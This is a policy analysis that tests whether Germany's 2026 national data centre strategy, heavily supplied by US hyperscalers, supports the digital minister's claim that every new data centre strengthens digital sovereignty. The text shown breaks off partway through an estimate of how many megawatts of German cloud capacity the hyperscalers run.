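# Digital sovereignty and US cloud companies in Germany's 2026 data centre plan

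## Germany's March 2026 data centre plan and the minister's claim

On 18 March 2026, the German federal government adopted its first national data centre strategy, which aims to at least double the country's data centre capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple its capacity for artificial intelligence. Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs, presented the strategy at a press conference in Berlin that week. "Every new data center in Germany strengthens our digital sovereignty," he said there, according to the AFP story *Germany vows to double data center capacity by 2030* in Hürriyet Daily News.

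Digital sovereignty is, roughly, the ability of a state, company or citizen to control, keep using and replace the digital systems they depend on. People disagree about the exact meaning. European politicians mostly use the phrase about US technology companies, and they have used it more often since relations with President Donald Trump's administration worsened over trade and defence. So Wildberger's claim seems odd at first, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the biggest spenders on German data infrastructure, as Rinke and Burger (2026) reported for Reuters just before the cabinet's decision.

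Harald Wehnes, a professor of computer science at the University of Würzburg, praised the plan. He thinks a country without its own computing power hands control over its data to others and risks becoming a "digital colony". But he told AFP that a Google or Amazon data centre in Frankfurt is "still subject to US law", and that real sovereignty comes only when the operators are fully subject to European law. Wildberger's claim concerns only the country where the computers are located, not who runs them.

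### Some terms

A data centre is a building, or part of one, full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network lines that keep them running. A company can put its own computers there, or it can rent computing from a provider over the internet, which is called the cloud. A cloud customer, such as a bank, opens an account, starts as many machines as it needs and pays for the time it uses them. The provider manages the machines with its own software, which it uses to control who can log in, where the data is stored and when updates happen.

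A hyperscaler is a company that runs such a cloud at very large scale worldwide. Here the word means Amazon (whose cloud is AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud).

In colocation, one company provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own computers. Colocation makes up over half of the German market, so the operator, which runs the computers and their software, often does not own the building. A "Google data centre in Frankfurt", for example, may well be in a building that another company owns. Wehnes's objection concerns the operator, so it would still apply if the building's owner were German.

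An AI chip is a processor that can do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. These operations make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. Nvidia, a US company, is the best-known supplier.

Training creates a model by repeatedly giving it text or other data, comparing its output with the right answer, and adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the next output is slightly better. For a large model, this takes thousands of closely connected AI chips weeks or months and produces a file of numbers. Running the model, which engineers call "inference", means using those numbers to compute an answer to a user's request. A single request needs only a few chips, but a popular model can receive so many requests that running it takes more chips than training it did. A country that loses its training capacity keeps any model whose file it holds, but if it loses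 the capacity to run models, the offices and factories that rely on them lose the service immediately.

Connected IT load is the electrical power, in megawatts (MW), that a data centre's computers can draw. *Data centers*, a report by the German technology news site Heise, explains that the government measures both of its targets this way. Because connected load is a maximum, it is a poor measure of actual use. Germany's 2,980 MW in 2025 would consume about 26 terawatt-hours if run at full load for a year, whereas all German data centres together used about 21, including cooling. Connected load also doesn't measure computing capacity, since newer chips do more computing per megawatt. The total counts a megawatt of Amazon's servers the same as a megawatt run by a German company.

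### What the cabinet adopted

The federal government's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Bundesregierung, 2026) aims to double total capacity from just under 3 gigawatts in 2025 to about 6 in 2030. It also aims to quadruple capacity for AI and high-performance computing (supercomputers and similar machines) from about 0.5 gigawatts to about 2 over the same period. Borderstep, the research institute whose estimates the government prefers, already expected 5 gigawatts in total by 2030, with 2 gigawatts of it usable for AI and high-performance computing. The minimum target for AI is therefore about the same as Borderstep's forecast, and only the overall target exceeds it, by roughly a gigawatt.

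The government lists 28 measures in three fields of action:

- energy and sustainability (10 measures)
- location and land (6)
- technology and sovereignty (12)

The government intends to start all of the plan's measures within 12 months, finish as many as practicable in that time, and publish an updated list every year. The plan is not binding. In *Germany's national Data Centre Strategy*, the law firm Ashurst describes it as a policy roadmap that now needs specific laws and decisions at several levels of government, and finds many of the action points still vague. Any measure that costs extra federal money also has to wait for the budget.

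The wording of the measures supports Ashurst's assessment. The government promises to propose measures on grid connections, "examine" a tax change, hold a dialogue with the energy industry and press for various things in Brussels. It does not promise to build data centres itself. In *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, a letter to the coalition's members of parliament on the day of the decision, Wildberger (2026) wrote that politicians would suggest sites and private companies would decide where to build. In a statement published by Bitkom (2026) the same day, the industry association's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called the plan an important signal but no great leap.

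The energy, land and tax measures cover faster grid connections, cheaper electricity, quicker permits and a bigger share of local business tax for towns that host data centres. By late 2026 some had become bills. One to loosen efficiency rules went to the cabinet in June, according to dpa-AFX's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026). The tax change was before parliament from September, but the Christian Democrat politician Thomas Jarzombek was still promising it on 2 December, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Konferenz des HPI* (2026).

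### Foreign investment and European preference

In the plan's table of strengths and weaknesses, the German government acknowledges a strong dependence on non-European hyperscalers in cloud computing, AI computing and platforms. It adds that these companies must obey not only EU law but also the cross-border laws of non-EU states. It writes that European alternatives are in part not yet competitive in range of services or scalability, and that lock-in (the costs and technical obstacles of changing supplier) makes it harder for customers to switch to them. Wehnes's point about US law is therefore much the same as one the government makes in the plan he was commenting on.

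Two pages later, the government welcomes investment from third countries but says it aims above all to strengthen German and European companies, including small firms and start-ups. These positions are compatible, but the plan applies the preference unevenly. Its 16 measures on energy and land make no distinction by nationality. Faster grid connections and cheaper electricity help any company that builds data centres, and presumably help the biggest builders most.

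The plan favours European firms in only some of its measures, all of them in the field of technology and sovereignty. The government wants at least one AI gigafactory (a very large AI data centre with EU co-funding) in Germany, led by a German operator. It plans to buy a sovereign cloud platform for AI in public administration, and it will promote joint European projects. It is relying on an EU law for stronger measures, such as easier public procurement of European cloud services and binding requirements for European content, but the European Commission had not yet proposed that law in March.

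Hardware also limits the ambition. The government writes that critical components of a European cloud "should" come only from trustworthy manufacturers. Heise reads that "should" as a sign that supply chains currently make an all-European data centre practically impossible. The government itself reports that Europe has no competitive processor cores or memory, and that existing and planned AI data centres in Germany rely on hardware from outside Europe.

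The plan sets targets for total megawatts and AI megawatts, but not for the share that European companies should run. In theory, Germany could meet both targets with US companies operating every additional megawatt.

### Two readings of the claim

The ministry's press release of 18 March, available in English as Silicon Saxony's *BMDS* (2026), has a slightly longer version of Wildberger's sentence, in which every new data centre strengthens sovereignty "and competitiveness". He stood by the sentence on 16 April, when he repeated the longer version before the Bundestag, the German parliament. The claim can mean at least two things.

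On a modest reading, the minister's claim means that every new data centre adds something to Germany's digital sovereignty. This fits the reasoning in the ministry's press release, which said that the data is physically processed within Germany's sphere of influence and that an ecosystem can develop around the site. Both reasons could apply to a Microsoft data centre as well as a German one, because German authorities can reach either building and local firms may get work from either.

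The minister's claim can be read to mean that every new data centre reduces Germany's dependence on US companies, and his statements give this reading some support. In his letter to the members of parliament, Wildberger wrote that data centres help to reduce "critical dependencies". In a Reuters interview summarised in Techzine's *Digital sovereignty requires cooperation, not isolation*, he said that Europe has to develop its own digital infrastructure to become less dependent on American technology companies, but he did not rule out cooperation with the United States or open markets. The government states in the introduction to the plan that digital sovereignty also means reducing dependence on powerful non-European suppliers, from software to chips. If so, a data centre that does not reduce this dependence contributes to digital sovereignty only in part, at best.

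The Bundestag speech supports both readings. Wildberger (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger, zur Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, said that Germany can develop and control technology for itself only with "eigene" data centres, and that these data centres reduce dependencies. He then named non-European cloud providers as a dependence that Germany already has. "Eigene" means "our own", which can cover data centres on German soil or data centres that Germans run, and this distinction is the point in dispute. He repeated his sentence about every new data centre, then said that the government was "at the same time" taking the next step and strengthening German and European cloud providers. If every new data centre already made Germany less dependent on American providers, it is hard to see why that would be a separate step. The modest reading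 therefore fits at least this part of the speech better.

A single data centre can satisfy the modest reading and fail the strong one. Suppose Amazon opens a new site near Frankfurt, local engineers find work there, and data moves to Germany from another country. Suppose also that, because of the new site, a few hundred German companies build their systems on Amazon's services and then find them hard to leave. Germany has gained something and has become more dependent on a US company. Because the minister said "every", one clear case like this would disprove the strong reading, though a weaker claim about most data centres, or about the build-out as a whole, could still be true.

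The modest reading has its own weakness, because almost any investment adds something and so would satisfy it. In ordinary speech, "strengthens" implies a net gain, so even the modest reading requires subtracting whatever a foreign-run site takes away.

The effect of a US data centre in Germany also depends on what would have happened without it. If the bank from the earlier example would have rented from the same US provider in Ireland or Virginia, a site in Frankfurt moves its data to Germany but does not change its supplier. If a German operator would have taken the same plot and grid connection, the US site has displaced a European one. This second case is a real possibility. The Bundesregierung describes grid connections as scarce, especially in the existing hotspots, with data centres competing for them against batteries and factories that are electrifying. Data centre operators would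 also compete with each other for these connections.

The modest reading depends largely on the effects of location, namely what powers German authorities gain over machines on German soil and how much business grows up around a data centre. The strong reading requires more evidence, starting with who runs the capacity and who sells the cloud services on top of it. Foreign laws and recorded cases of suppliers cutting customers off help show whether dependence on a US operator in Frankfurt is dangerous in practice or mainly in theory. Working European projects, and technical estimates of what their computers can train and run, indicate whether customers have an alternative. Buyers' behaviour also matters, because a European data centre that wins no customers from the hyperscalers does not reduce that dependence.

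## What it takes to control a data centre

Control of a data centre depends on more than its location. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), all connected with the Oxford Internet Institute, divide control of a country's AI computing into three questions: how much of it is on the country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies make the chips. They think the most relevant question depends on the government's goals. Germany's plan sets targets only for territory.

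### Territory, operators and chips

Hawkins and colleagues counted the cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, of nine cloud providers that sell to the general public. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). Together, the nine have about 70% of the global market. The researchers checked the providers' customer websites to see where each one offered AI chips at the end of 2024, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald.

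The census found 225 regions, and 132 of them, in 33 countries, offered AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In 24 of those countries customers could rent chips suitable for training models, and in the other nine only chips for running them.

The EU had 27 of the 132 AI regions on its territory, more than the United States (26) or China (22). But US companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six. US and Chinese companies therefore ran at least 21 of the 27 regions in the EU.

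Europe does worst on chips. Only the United States and China had AI chips from domestic suppliers, and US chipmakers supplied over 95% of the total, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart of the Oxford data. Even the Chinese companies used Nvidia chips in 16 of the 19 regions they ran abroad.

Germany meets the territory test, since all three US hyperscalers sell cloud services from Frankfurt, but it fails the chip test. Its position on operators is less clear. Hawkins and colleagues write that only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" have AI regions at home run by their own companies. Hetzner is the only German company among the nine companies, so any German claim to belong to that group depends on Hetzner alone.

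The census records which types of chip a region offers but not how many, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* points out this large gap in describing the same method. The census also leaves out smaller local clouds, companies' private clusters and publicly funded computing centres. Germany probably looks weaker as a result, because the government lists its public research centres among the country's strengths.

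In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring size by weighting data centres by investment. They collected 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI use. They could confirm a domestic operator for only 11% of the value. These figures are rough because they found the projects through news reports and other public sources, stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024, and could not identify any operator for 36% of the value. Still, both datasets suggest that US companies operate a large share of the AI computing outside the United States.

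Richardson and colleagues also explain why the operator's nationality matters in law. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it also has authority over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. So Germany and the United States can both claim authority over an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, and the claims can conflict. The authors estimate how far the US claims could reach by adding the 54% of world capacity that is inside the United States to the US-operated share of the rest:

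0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

That would give the US government a possible legal claim on about three quarters of the world's computing capacity. But control, meaning the ability to access the data or stop the machines, depends on a government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries involved.

### Adding the control plane and the models

Two more layers matter for a customer in Germany, and neither is among the three levels that Hawkins and colleagues use.

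The control plane is the software a provider uses to manage its cloud. When a bank starts a new machine, this software checks the bank's account, picks a physical server, connects storage and a network, and gives the bank access. It can also close the account. Whoever runs the software can see which machines exist and stop any of them from anywhere with a connection. The paper *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly defines sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate those decisions and act on them.

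The operator usually runs its own control plane, so identifying the operator also identifies who controls this layer. The distinction matters when a German company or authority runs a site with a US company's cloud software, because the operator still needs updates from the United States.

AI models are the other addition. The developer of an open-weight model, such as France's Mistral or Alibaba's Qwen, publishes the numbers that make up the model, so any data centre with enough chips can run a copy. Developers of proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep those numbers and decide where the models run. They sell access mainly through Amazon, Microsoft and Google and largely bypass European clouds, according to Tech Policy Press. Even "OpenAI for Germany", which the German software company SAP markets as sovereign, runs on Microsoft's Azure. A German operator could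 therefore own the building, the machines and the control plane and still be unable to offer the model its customers want.

Sovereignty can vary between these layers within a single data centre. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that states may seek it in some layers while they depend on foreign suppliers in others. Many governments no longer treat a data centre's location as enough to make it sovereign. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, which is critical of strict rules, reports that many countries now insist on full operational control and some on majority local ownership.

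### One site near Frankfurt, four arrangements

A US hyperscaler could own and run a data centre near Frankfurt with 100 MW of connected IT load, a little over 3% of Germany's total in 2025. The hyperscaler could instead rent the building from a German landlord. The site could also belong to a German cloud company that uses Nvidia chips, or to a public research centre. In all four cases, the same 100 MW would count towards the government's target.

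A data centre's customer might face four threats: a foreign government might demand the customer's data, the service might stop, a supplier might refuse to deliver chips or updates, or the price might rise steeply. According to Lawfare, the risk of the service stopping now drives European concern about US technology companies. The ratings below are based on reasoning about who holds which powers, not on a count of incidents.

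| Arrangement | Foreign demand for data | Suspended service | Refusal of chips or updates | Steep price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler owns and runs the site | High: US law binds the parent company | High: the company can close accounts from abroad | Low: it designs its own chips or buys in bulk, and writes its own updates | High: leaving can mean rebuilding software |
| German landlord, US hyperscaler as tenant | High: the landlord has no say over the data | High: the landlord controls the power supply, not the accounts | Low: the tenant brings its own chips and software | High: the landlord sets the rent, not the cloud prices |
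| German cloud company on Nvidia chips | Low, if it has no US parent or US business | Low, except for any US software or models it relies on | High, but the damage is slow | Medium: depends on chip prices and on how easily customers can leave |
| Public research centre | Low | Low, but it offers no permanent commercial service | High, but the damage is slow | Low for researchers; the state pays more for the next machine |

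A German landlord makes almost no difference to the cloud customer. It can switch off the power or refuse to renew the lease, but it can't read the tenant's data, protect it from a US order or reopen a closed account. With a German landlord, though, Germany keeps the building and its scarce grid connection if the hyperscaler leaves. The reverse also happens, when a German cloud company rents space from a US landlord. The company keeps its customers' data and accounts but could lose the room that houses its servers.

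Encryption can lower the risk in the first column. If the customer alone holds the keys, a provider that receives a US order can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for stored data but less well for data in use, because a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it.

The hyperscaler is in a strong position on chips because it is among the world's biggest buyers and, as a US company, is less likely than a German one to lose access to US technology. A German cloud company depends on Nvidia and on US export rules for every expansion. Choosing a domestic operator does not remove this dependence, since Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information.

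A "high" rating in the chip column is less urgent than a "high" rating for suspended service. Chips already running in Frankfurt keep working if their maker refuses to sell more. The operator loses spare parts, newer chips and, over time, security fixes, but it has months or years to work around the problem, while a customer whose cloud account is closed has perhaps minutes. The German company using Nvidia chips is therefore in a much better position than the hyperscaler's customer, even though the table shows a serious weakness for each.

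The research centre looks best overall but serves a different purpose. The German government names the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which combines the national centres in Stuttgart, Jülich and Garching, as an example of excellent public computing. Such centres mostly give scientists a share of machine time for particular projects. A hospital can't run its patient records on them day and night, so a 100 MW research centre would do little for most of the companies and offices that now depend on US clouds.

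Price is the only threat that does not depend on a political conflict. The Bundesbank (2026), Germany's central bank, writes that market concentration lets the dominant providers largely set prices and makes it harder for new European companies to enter the market and grow. Customers accept this partly because they are locked in. According to Bündnis F5's *Stellungnahme zur Entwicklung der nationalen Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, a submission to the digital ministry by an alliance of five civil-society organisations, lock-in arises because many customers build all their systems on one provider's proprietary data formats, interfaces and services. The alliance also argues that hyperscaler investment in Germany keeps strengthening these closed systems.

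A German company could also raise its prices. The customer's best protection against price increases is being able to switch providers, so open formats matter more here than the provider's nationality.

### What German soil alone gives

All four arrangements put the machines in Germany, which has several advantages. The OECD lists faster responses for nearby users, local jobs and investment, and physical jurisdiction, which lets a government enforce its rules and manage access to the computing power. German inspectors can enter the building and check its safety or energy use. A German court can order the operator to preserve evidence or delete data, and can fine the operator or seize its property if it refuses. The town can collect local business tax. In an emergency, the authorities can guard the data centre, supply fuel for its generators or shut the site down.

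None of this would be possible at a data centre in Virginia, so the modest reading of Wildberger's claim has some substance.

But these powers are much more useful for stopping a data centre than for keeping it running. Suppose the US operator withdraws and German officials take over the Frankfurt site with the electricity on and the computers working. The data on the disks is encrypted, and the keys may be in a system abroad. Customers can't log in if the login service depended on a control plane elsewhere. Technicians could wipe the machines and install other software, but hyperscalers fit many of their servers with security chips that accept only software with the company's digital signature. Even if the servers accept other software, building a usable cloud could take months, and wiping the disks destroys the customers' data unless they have copies somewhere else.

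The officials might instead manage to keep the old system running, especially if its designers had prepared it to work without a connection to the parent company. But without updates, new security holes would stay open, and the digital certificates that let machines recognise one another would expire.

Court orders have a similar weakness. A judge in Frankfurt can forbid a provider to cut off a German customer and fine it for disobeying. The fine may well work if the company is free to comply. But if US law requires the company to stop the service, it has to decide which government to disobey, and the customer has no service in the meantime. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues more generally that if a state has no fallback capacity of its own, others can disregard its rules just when they matter most.

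### Does US investment protect Germany?

One argument would still support the strong reading of Wildberger's claim, or something close to it. The argument is that if US companies build enough data centres in Germany, the two countries become so entangled that the United States can't harm German users without badly hurting itself. Markus Beckedahl, a German digital-rights campaigner, described this argument and called it absurd in an article for the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie on 29 October 2026, *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (roughly, "Becoming digitally sovereign with more dependence?").

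Beckedahl attributes the argument to the federal government but names no minister and quotes no statement. He infers it mainly from the government's actions, such as its warm welcome for Nvidia and Amazon at an investor summit. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has encouraged such investment, but his argument in June 2025 was about competitiveness, not protection from Washington. After meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that month, he emphasised Germany's "claim to leadership" in AI, and the two agreed that Nvidia would invest in AI infrastructure in Germany with German partners, according to heise online's *Germany wants to lead in AI*.

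In the introduction to the data centre plan, the Bundesregierung makes nearly the opposite argument, that Germany must build its own capabilities so that unfriendly actors cannot use control of critical computing and communication networks to apply economic pressure. The mutual-dependence argument is therefore best treated as Beckedahl's interpretation of the government's behaviour. It is still worth testing because it is the most direct reason to think a US-run site could make Germany safer.

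The argument treats Amazon's German data centres as a kind of hostage. Amazon puts several billion euros' worth of buildings and machines near Frankfurt. If the US government orders it to stop serving Germans, it loses the income, and Germany might seize the property. Amazon knows this and lobbies hard against any such order. Every new site increases what it could lose. The difficulty with seized machines doesn't defeat this reasoning, because the property only has to be valuable to Amazon.

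Beckedahl objects that Germany's own stake grows too. After each shock, he writes, Germans are alarmed, then relieved, and end up a little more dependent than before, and dependence makes a country open to blackmail. His main example is the plan for Germany's intelligence services to share secrets through Google's cloud software under German control, as the armed forces already do. No US data centre is involved, but he points out that the agencies could still come under pressure through the software updates.

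The hostage argument has other problems. The US government would make the decision, while Amazon would bear most of the cost, and a president in a serious dispute might accept that. Timing also favours the United States, because a German hospital could lose its systems within hours, while Amazon would lose part of one country's revenue over the following months. Most of the plausible threats are also small, such as closing the accounts of one official or one agency. That would cost a hyperscaler almost nothing, and Germany would be unlikely to seize a data centre in response.

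Richardson and colleagues, two of whom work at the US think tank RAND, suggest that data centre operators may be the United States' second most far-reaching means of influencing AI development abroad, after export controls on chips. They add that US policymakers could look for ways to keep US companies operating in strategic locations. Political scientists use the term "weaponized interdependence" when a state uses its position at the centre of a shared network to watch or exclude others. *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) applies the idea to US and Chinese cloud data centres.

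A defender of US investment can answer that Beckedahl's alternative also has drawbacks. The ICLE, a US research centre for law and economics, argued in May 2026 that the gap between the best AI systems and the next best was widening, so users who lose access to the best ones fall further behind. (Tech Policy Press disagrees and thinks open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen have caught up.) Brookings (2026) adds that AI has choke points ranging from minerals and energy to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence" as the practical alternative to complete self-sufficiency. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* directly supports part of the hostage argument, saying that a country that is an indispensable customer may be able to deter a supplier from cutting it off.

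This is a good argument against Germany doing without US technology altogether, but a weaker one for simply adding US data centres. Managed interdependence, as Brookings describes it, means diversifying suppliers and making systems portable between them, and another hyperscaler site in Frankfurt does neither. Stanford FSI also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, before suppliers look for other customers. Europe also doesn't fully control its leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, but US pressure has already helped stop it from selling those machines to China.

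US investment in Germany probably makes a complete cut-off less likely, because the companies would fight it. It offers much less protection against a demand for data, a targeted suspension or a price rise, and it makes all three more damaging if more German customers come to rely on the new sites. The Portulans Institute recommends that a country keep a deliberately small amount of computing under its own or pooled control, enough to make dependence reversible. A German bank, for example, could keep a working copy of its most important systems with a second provider and regularly test that it can switch.

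## Who runs and uses Germany's data centres

A list of operators with the connected IT load each one runs in Germany would most directly test the strong reading of Wildberger's claim, but no such list is public. When Bundestag members from the left-wing party Die Linke asked about new data centres and their operators in summer 2026, the government replied in *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that it has no comprehensive list, partly because the projects are mostly private. It has confidential details of some projects but says it can't publish them. It will compare capacity with its targets for the first time at the end of the legislative term, in 2029.

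Other data cover buildings, investment, cloud revenue and megawatts by type of use. They give quite different impressions of how dependent Germany is.

### What the 2,980 megawatts include

The plan's baseline of 2,980 MW comes from Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025), a study by the Borderstep Institute. Borderstep estimates the total with a model based partly on server sales data. It also keeps a database of 600 data centres, but these account for only 60% of the capacity. The rest is mostly in the server rooms of companies and public authorities, which publish hardly any information about them.

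Installations below 100 kilowatts make up 27% of Germany's total data centre capacity, or about 800 MW. Many of these are server rooms that few people would call data centres. According to Bitkom, the hundred or so largest sites, with more than 5 MW each, provide about half of the capacity. Over a third of the national total is in and around Frankfurt.

Wagner (2026), who works on digital infrastructure at Bitkom, showed Borderstep's figures by type of use in a June presentation:

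| Type of use | 2025 (MW) | Forecast for 2030 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 1,450 | 2,670 |
| Edge | 240 | 1,010 |
| Traditional | 1,290 | 1,360 |
| Total | 2,980 | 5,040 |

Edge data centres are small sites near users or machines that need fast responses, such as those in a factory. Traditional capacity is computers that companies and authorities use without a cloud, either in their own buildings or in rented colocation space.

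Traditional capacity matters for sovereignty because its users mostly run it themselves. A German machine builder with its own servers may depend on US chips and software, but no cloud provider can close its account. German operators therefore already run a large part of Germany's computing. But Borderstep expects traditional capacity to grow by only 70 MW by 2030, compared with 1,220 MW for cloud.

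### Why estimates of AI capacity differ

The figures for AI are less certain. The text of Borderstep's study puts the share of systems used for AI and high-performance computing at 15%, which would be about 450 MW. The study's chart data, in a presentation by Bitkom (2025), show 530 MW (nearly 18%). The German government's plan gives the figure as "just under 500 MW". Quadrupling this capacity could therefore mean reaching about 1,800 to 2,120 MW, depending on the starting figure.

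The consulting firm Deloitte puts the figure for the same year at 1.6 gigawatts, about three times as much. The German government explains in a footnote to the plan that Deloitte counts data centres that could in principle run AI, whereas Borderstep counts systems that people use for AI or high-performance computing. A hall with enough power and cooling for AI servers could count towards Deloitte's total even if it is full of ordinary web servers. Deloitte's criterion is also generous, because Borderstep found that almost all German data centres outside research still use air cooling, which makes them only partly suitable for the most powerful systems.

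How ambitious the plan looks depends on the estimate. Going from 530 megawatts to about 2 gigawatts would be a large expansion, but by Deloitte's count Germany would already have most of the 2 gigawatts. The government bases its target on Borderstep's estimate. Elsewhere in the plan, it cites Deloitte's 1.6 gigawatts as the *demand* for AI computing in 2025, which could triple to 4.8 gigawatts by 2030.

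AI and high-performance computing use 670 MW, about 20% of German data centre capacity, according to Bitkom figures published in November 2026 and reported in a dpa-AFX story in BÖRSE ONLINE. These figures imply a total of roughly 3,350 MW and growth in AI capacity of about 26% in a year. AI capacity would have to grow by about 33% a year to reach 2,120 MW by 2030. Neither study breaks down AI capacity by operator.

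### The tenants behind the landlords

Colocation grew by 17.5% in a year and passed half of German data centre capacity for the first time in 2025. Borderstep attributes much of this growth to cloud providers renting space. International hyperscalers are especially important tenants. They run large data centres of their own in many other countries, but Borderstep wrote in 2025 that they had practically none in Germany so far.

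Ownership figures therefore miss much of the hyperscalers' capacity. If a German property company owns a 100 MW building and leases 80 MW to Microsoft and 20 MW to a German bank, a count by owner would record all 100 MW as German, while a count by operator would record 80 MW as American and 20 MW as German. The count by operator is the relevant one for most of the threats in the previous section.

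The US company Vantage Data Centers operates in Germany through a GmbH, a German limited company. According to its submission to the digital ministry, *Konsultation für eine Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (Vantage Data Centers, 2025), this subsidiary designs, builds and runs data centres in Germany for well-known hyperscalers, cloud providers and multinational companies. A count by registered owner would therefore list the subsidiary as German, while a count by parent company would list it as American. Neither count would show which hyperscaler uses the servers.

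The word "operator" can mislead, because in German statistics and press reports it often means the company that runs a data centre's power and cooling. Germany's energy efficiency law separates operators of data centres from operators of information technology, and a bill before parliament in July would require IT operators to help colocation companies with their reporting. That could in time produce better data about tenants. But the bill would also let data centres withhold trade secrets from publication, and Die Linke complained that the public would lose access to essential information. The government replied that EU law allows this exception.

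Ownership figures could also change while control stays the same. Borderstep expects colocation to exceed 60% of capacity by 2030, but warns that hyperscalers may start to build more of their own sites in Germany, as they do elsewhere. If Microsoft moved its servers from a rented hall into its own, American ownership would rise in the statistics, although Microsoft would still run the same servers.

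### What the investment figures cover

According to Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), investment in German data centres will reach a record 23.5 billion euros in 2026, 57% more than the year before. That implies about 15 billion euros for 2025, which is close to the total of Borderstep's figures for that year: 3.3 billion euros for buildings, power and cooling, and 12 billion for computers, storage and network equipment. Nearly four fifths of the 2025 investment therefore went into IT hardware, much of which contains US chips.

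AI data centres weigh heavily in investment totals because their hardware is expensive. Deutsche Telekom estimated the cost of one new 12 MW AI data centre in Munich at a billion euros, or over 80 million per megawatt. A 57% rise in spending therefore doesn't mean 57% more megawatts. Bitkom's totals also don't show how much of the money came from German, other European or US companies.

The hyperscalers announce their own sums, which differ in period and purpose:

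- Amazon pledged 8.8 billion euros in 2024 for its Frankfurt cloud region up to 2026, in addition to the money for its separate European cloud in Brandenburg. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, an article for the US trade magazine CRN, links to a newer report of an $18 billion AWS bet on German AI data centres, which may overlap with earlier pledges.
- Microsoft announced 3.2 billion euros in February 2024 to more than double its AI and cloud capacity in Germany and to train workers. Its new sites include the Rhineland's lignite-mining area, west of Cologne.
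- Google announced 5.5 billion euros in November 2025 for the years 2026 to 2029. The plans include a new data centre in Dietzenbach and an expansion in Hanau, both near Frankfurt, but the sum also covers offices.

Spread evenly over four years, Google's pledge comes to about 1.4 billion euros a year, or 6% of Bitkom's total for 2026. A hyperscaler's investment can understate how much capacity it uses, because in rented buildings the landlord pays for the construction and the hyperscaler pays only for its servers and the rent. A pledge can also overstate that capacity, since some of the money goes to offices or training and plans can change.

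In November 2026, Euronews' *Allemagne : près de 100 projets de centres de données pour l’IA* (2026) counted nearly 100 AI data centre projects in Germany and described US groups as leading them. The German version, Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026), says only that US companies are behind many of the projects. Project counts don't reflect size, so neither version gives the US companies' share of capacity.

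### The hyperscalers' share of cloud revenue

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70% of the European cloud market, according to *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) by Synergy Research Group, a US market research company. European providers have 15%, and smaller US and Asian companies have the rest. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the two largest European providers, have 2% each.

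European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has hardly changed since. Their revenue in Europe more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to 61 billion euros. New European data centres can likewise succeed commercially without reducing the hyperscalers' share.

The difference in investment is even larger. European providers earned about 9 billion euros from their 15% share of the European cloud market in 2024, while Synergy estimates that US cloud providers invest about 10 billion euros in Europe every quarter. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, called this "an impossible hill to climb" for anyone who wants to challenge them. The three hyperscalers already operate more than 140 very large data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*.

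Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (June 2026) still puts the three companies' share at about 70%, but it takes the number from Synergy, so it is not independent confirmation. Haranas reports that Google's worldwide share rose by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon's fell by three. Two newcomers to Synergy's global top ten, Anthropic and SpaceX, are also American. Competition is changing the order of the US companies, but there is little sign that European companies are catching up.

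Synergy's release gives no separate share for Germany, although it names Germany and the United Kingdom as Europe's two largest cloud markets. Germany might differ somewhat from the European average because SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Hetzner are based there, but that is a guess.

Cloud revenue addresses the concerns of Wildberger's critics more directly than building ownership does, because it shows which companies customers pay for their computing. Synergy counts rented computing, platforms for building software and hosted private clouds, but not the servers that companies run for themselves or finished programs such as Microsoft's office software, on which many German authorities depend. Revenue also understates the capacity of cheaper providers. If a European provider charges half as much as Amazon for the same machine, it needs twice the capacity to earn the same revenue.

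### A rough estimate for all computing in Germany

Combining Synergy's shares with Borderstep's megawatts gives a rough idea of who runs what. If the three hyperscalers' share of German cloud capacity matched their 70% share of European revenue, they would run:

0.70 × 1,450 MW ≈ 1,015 MW

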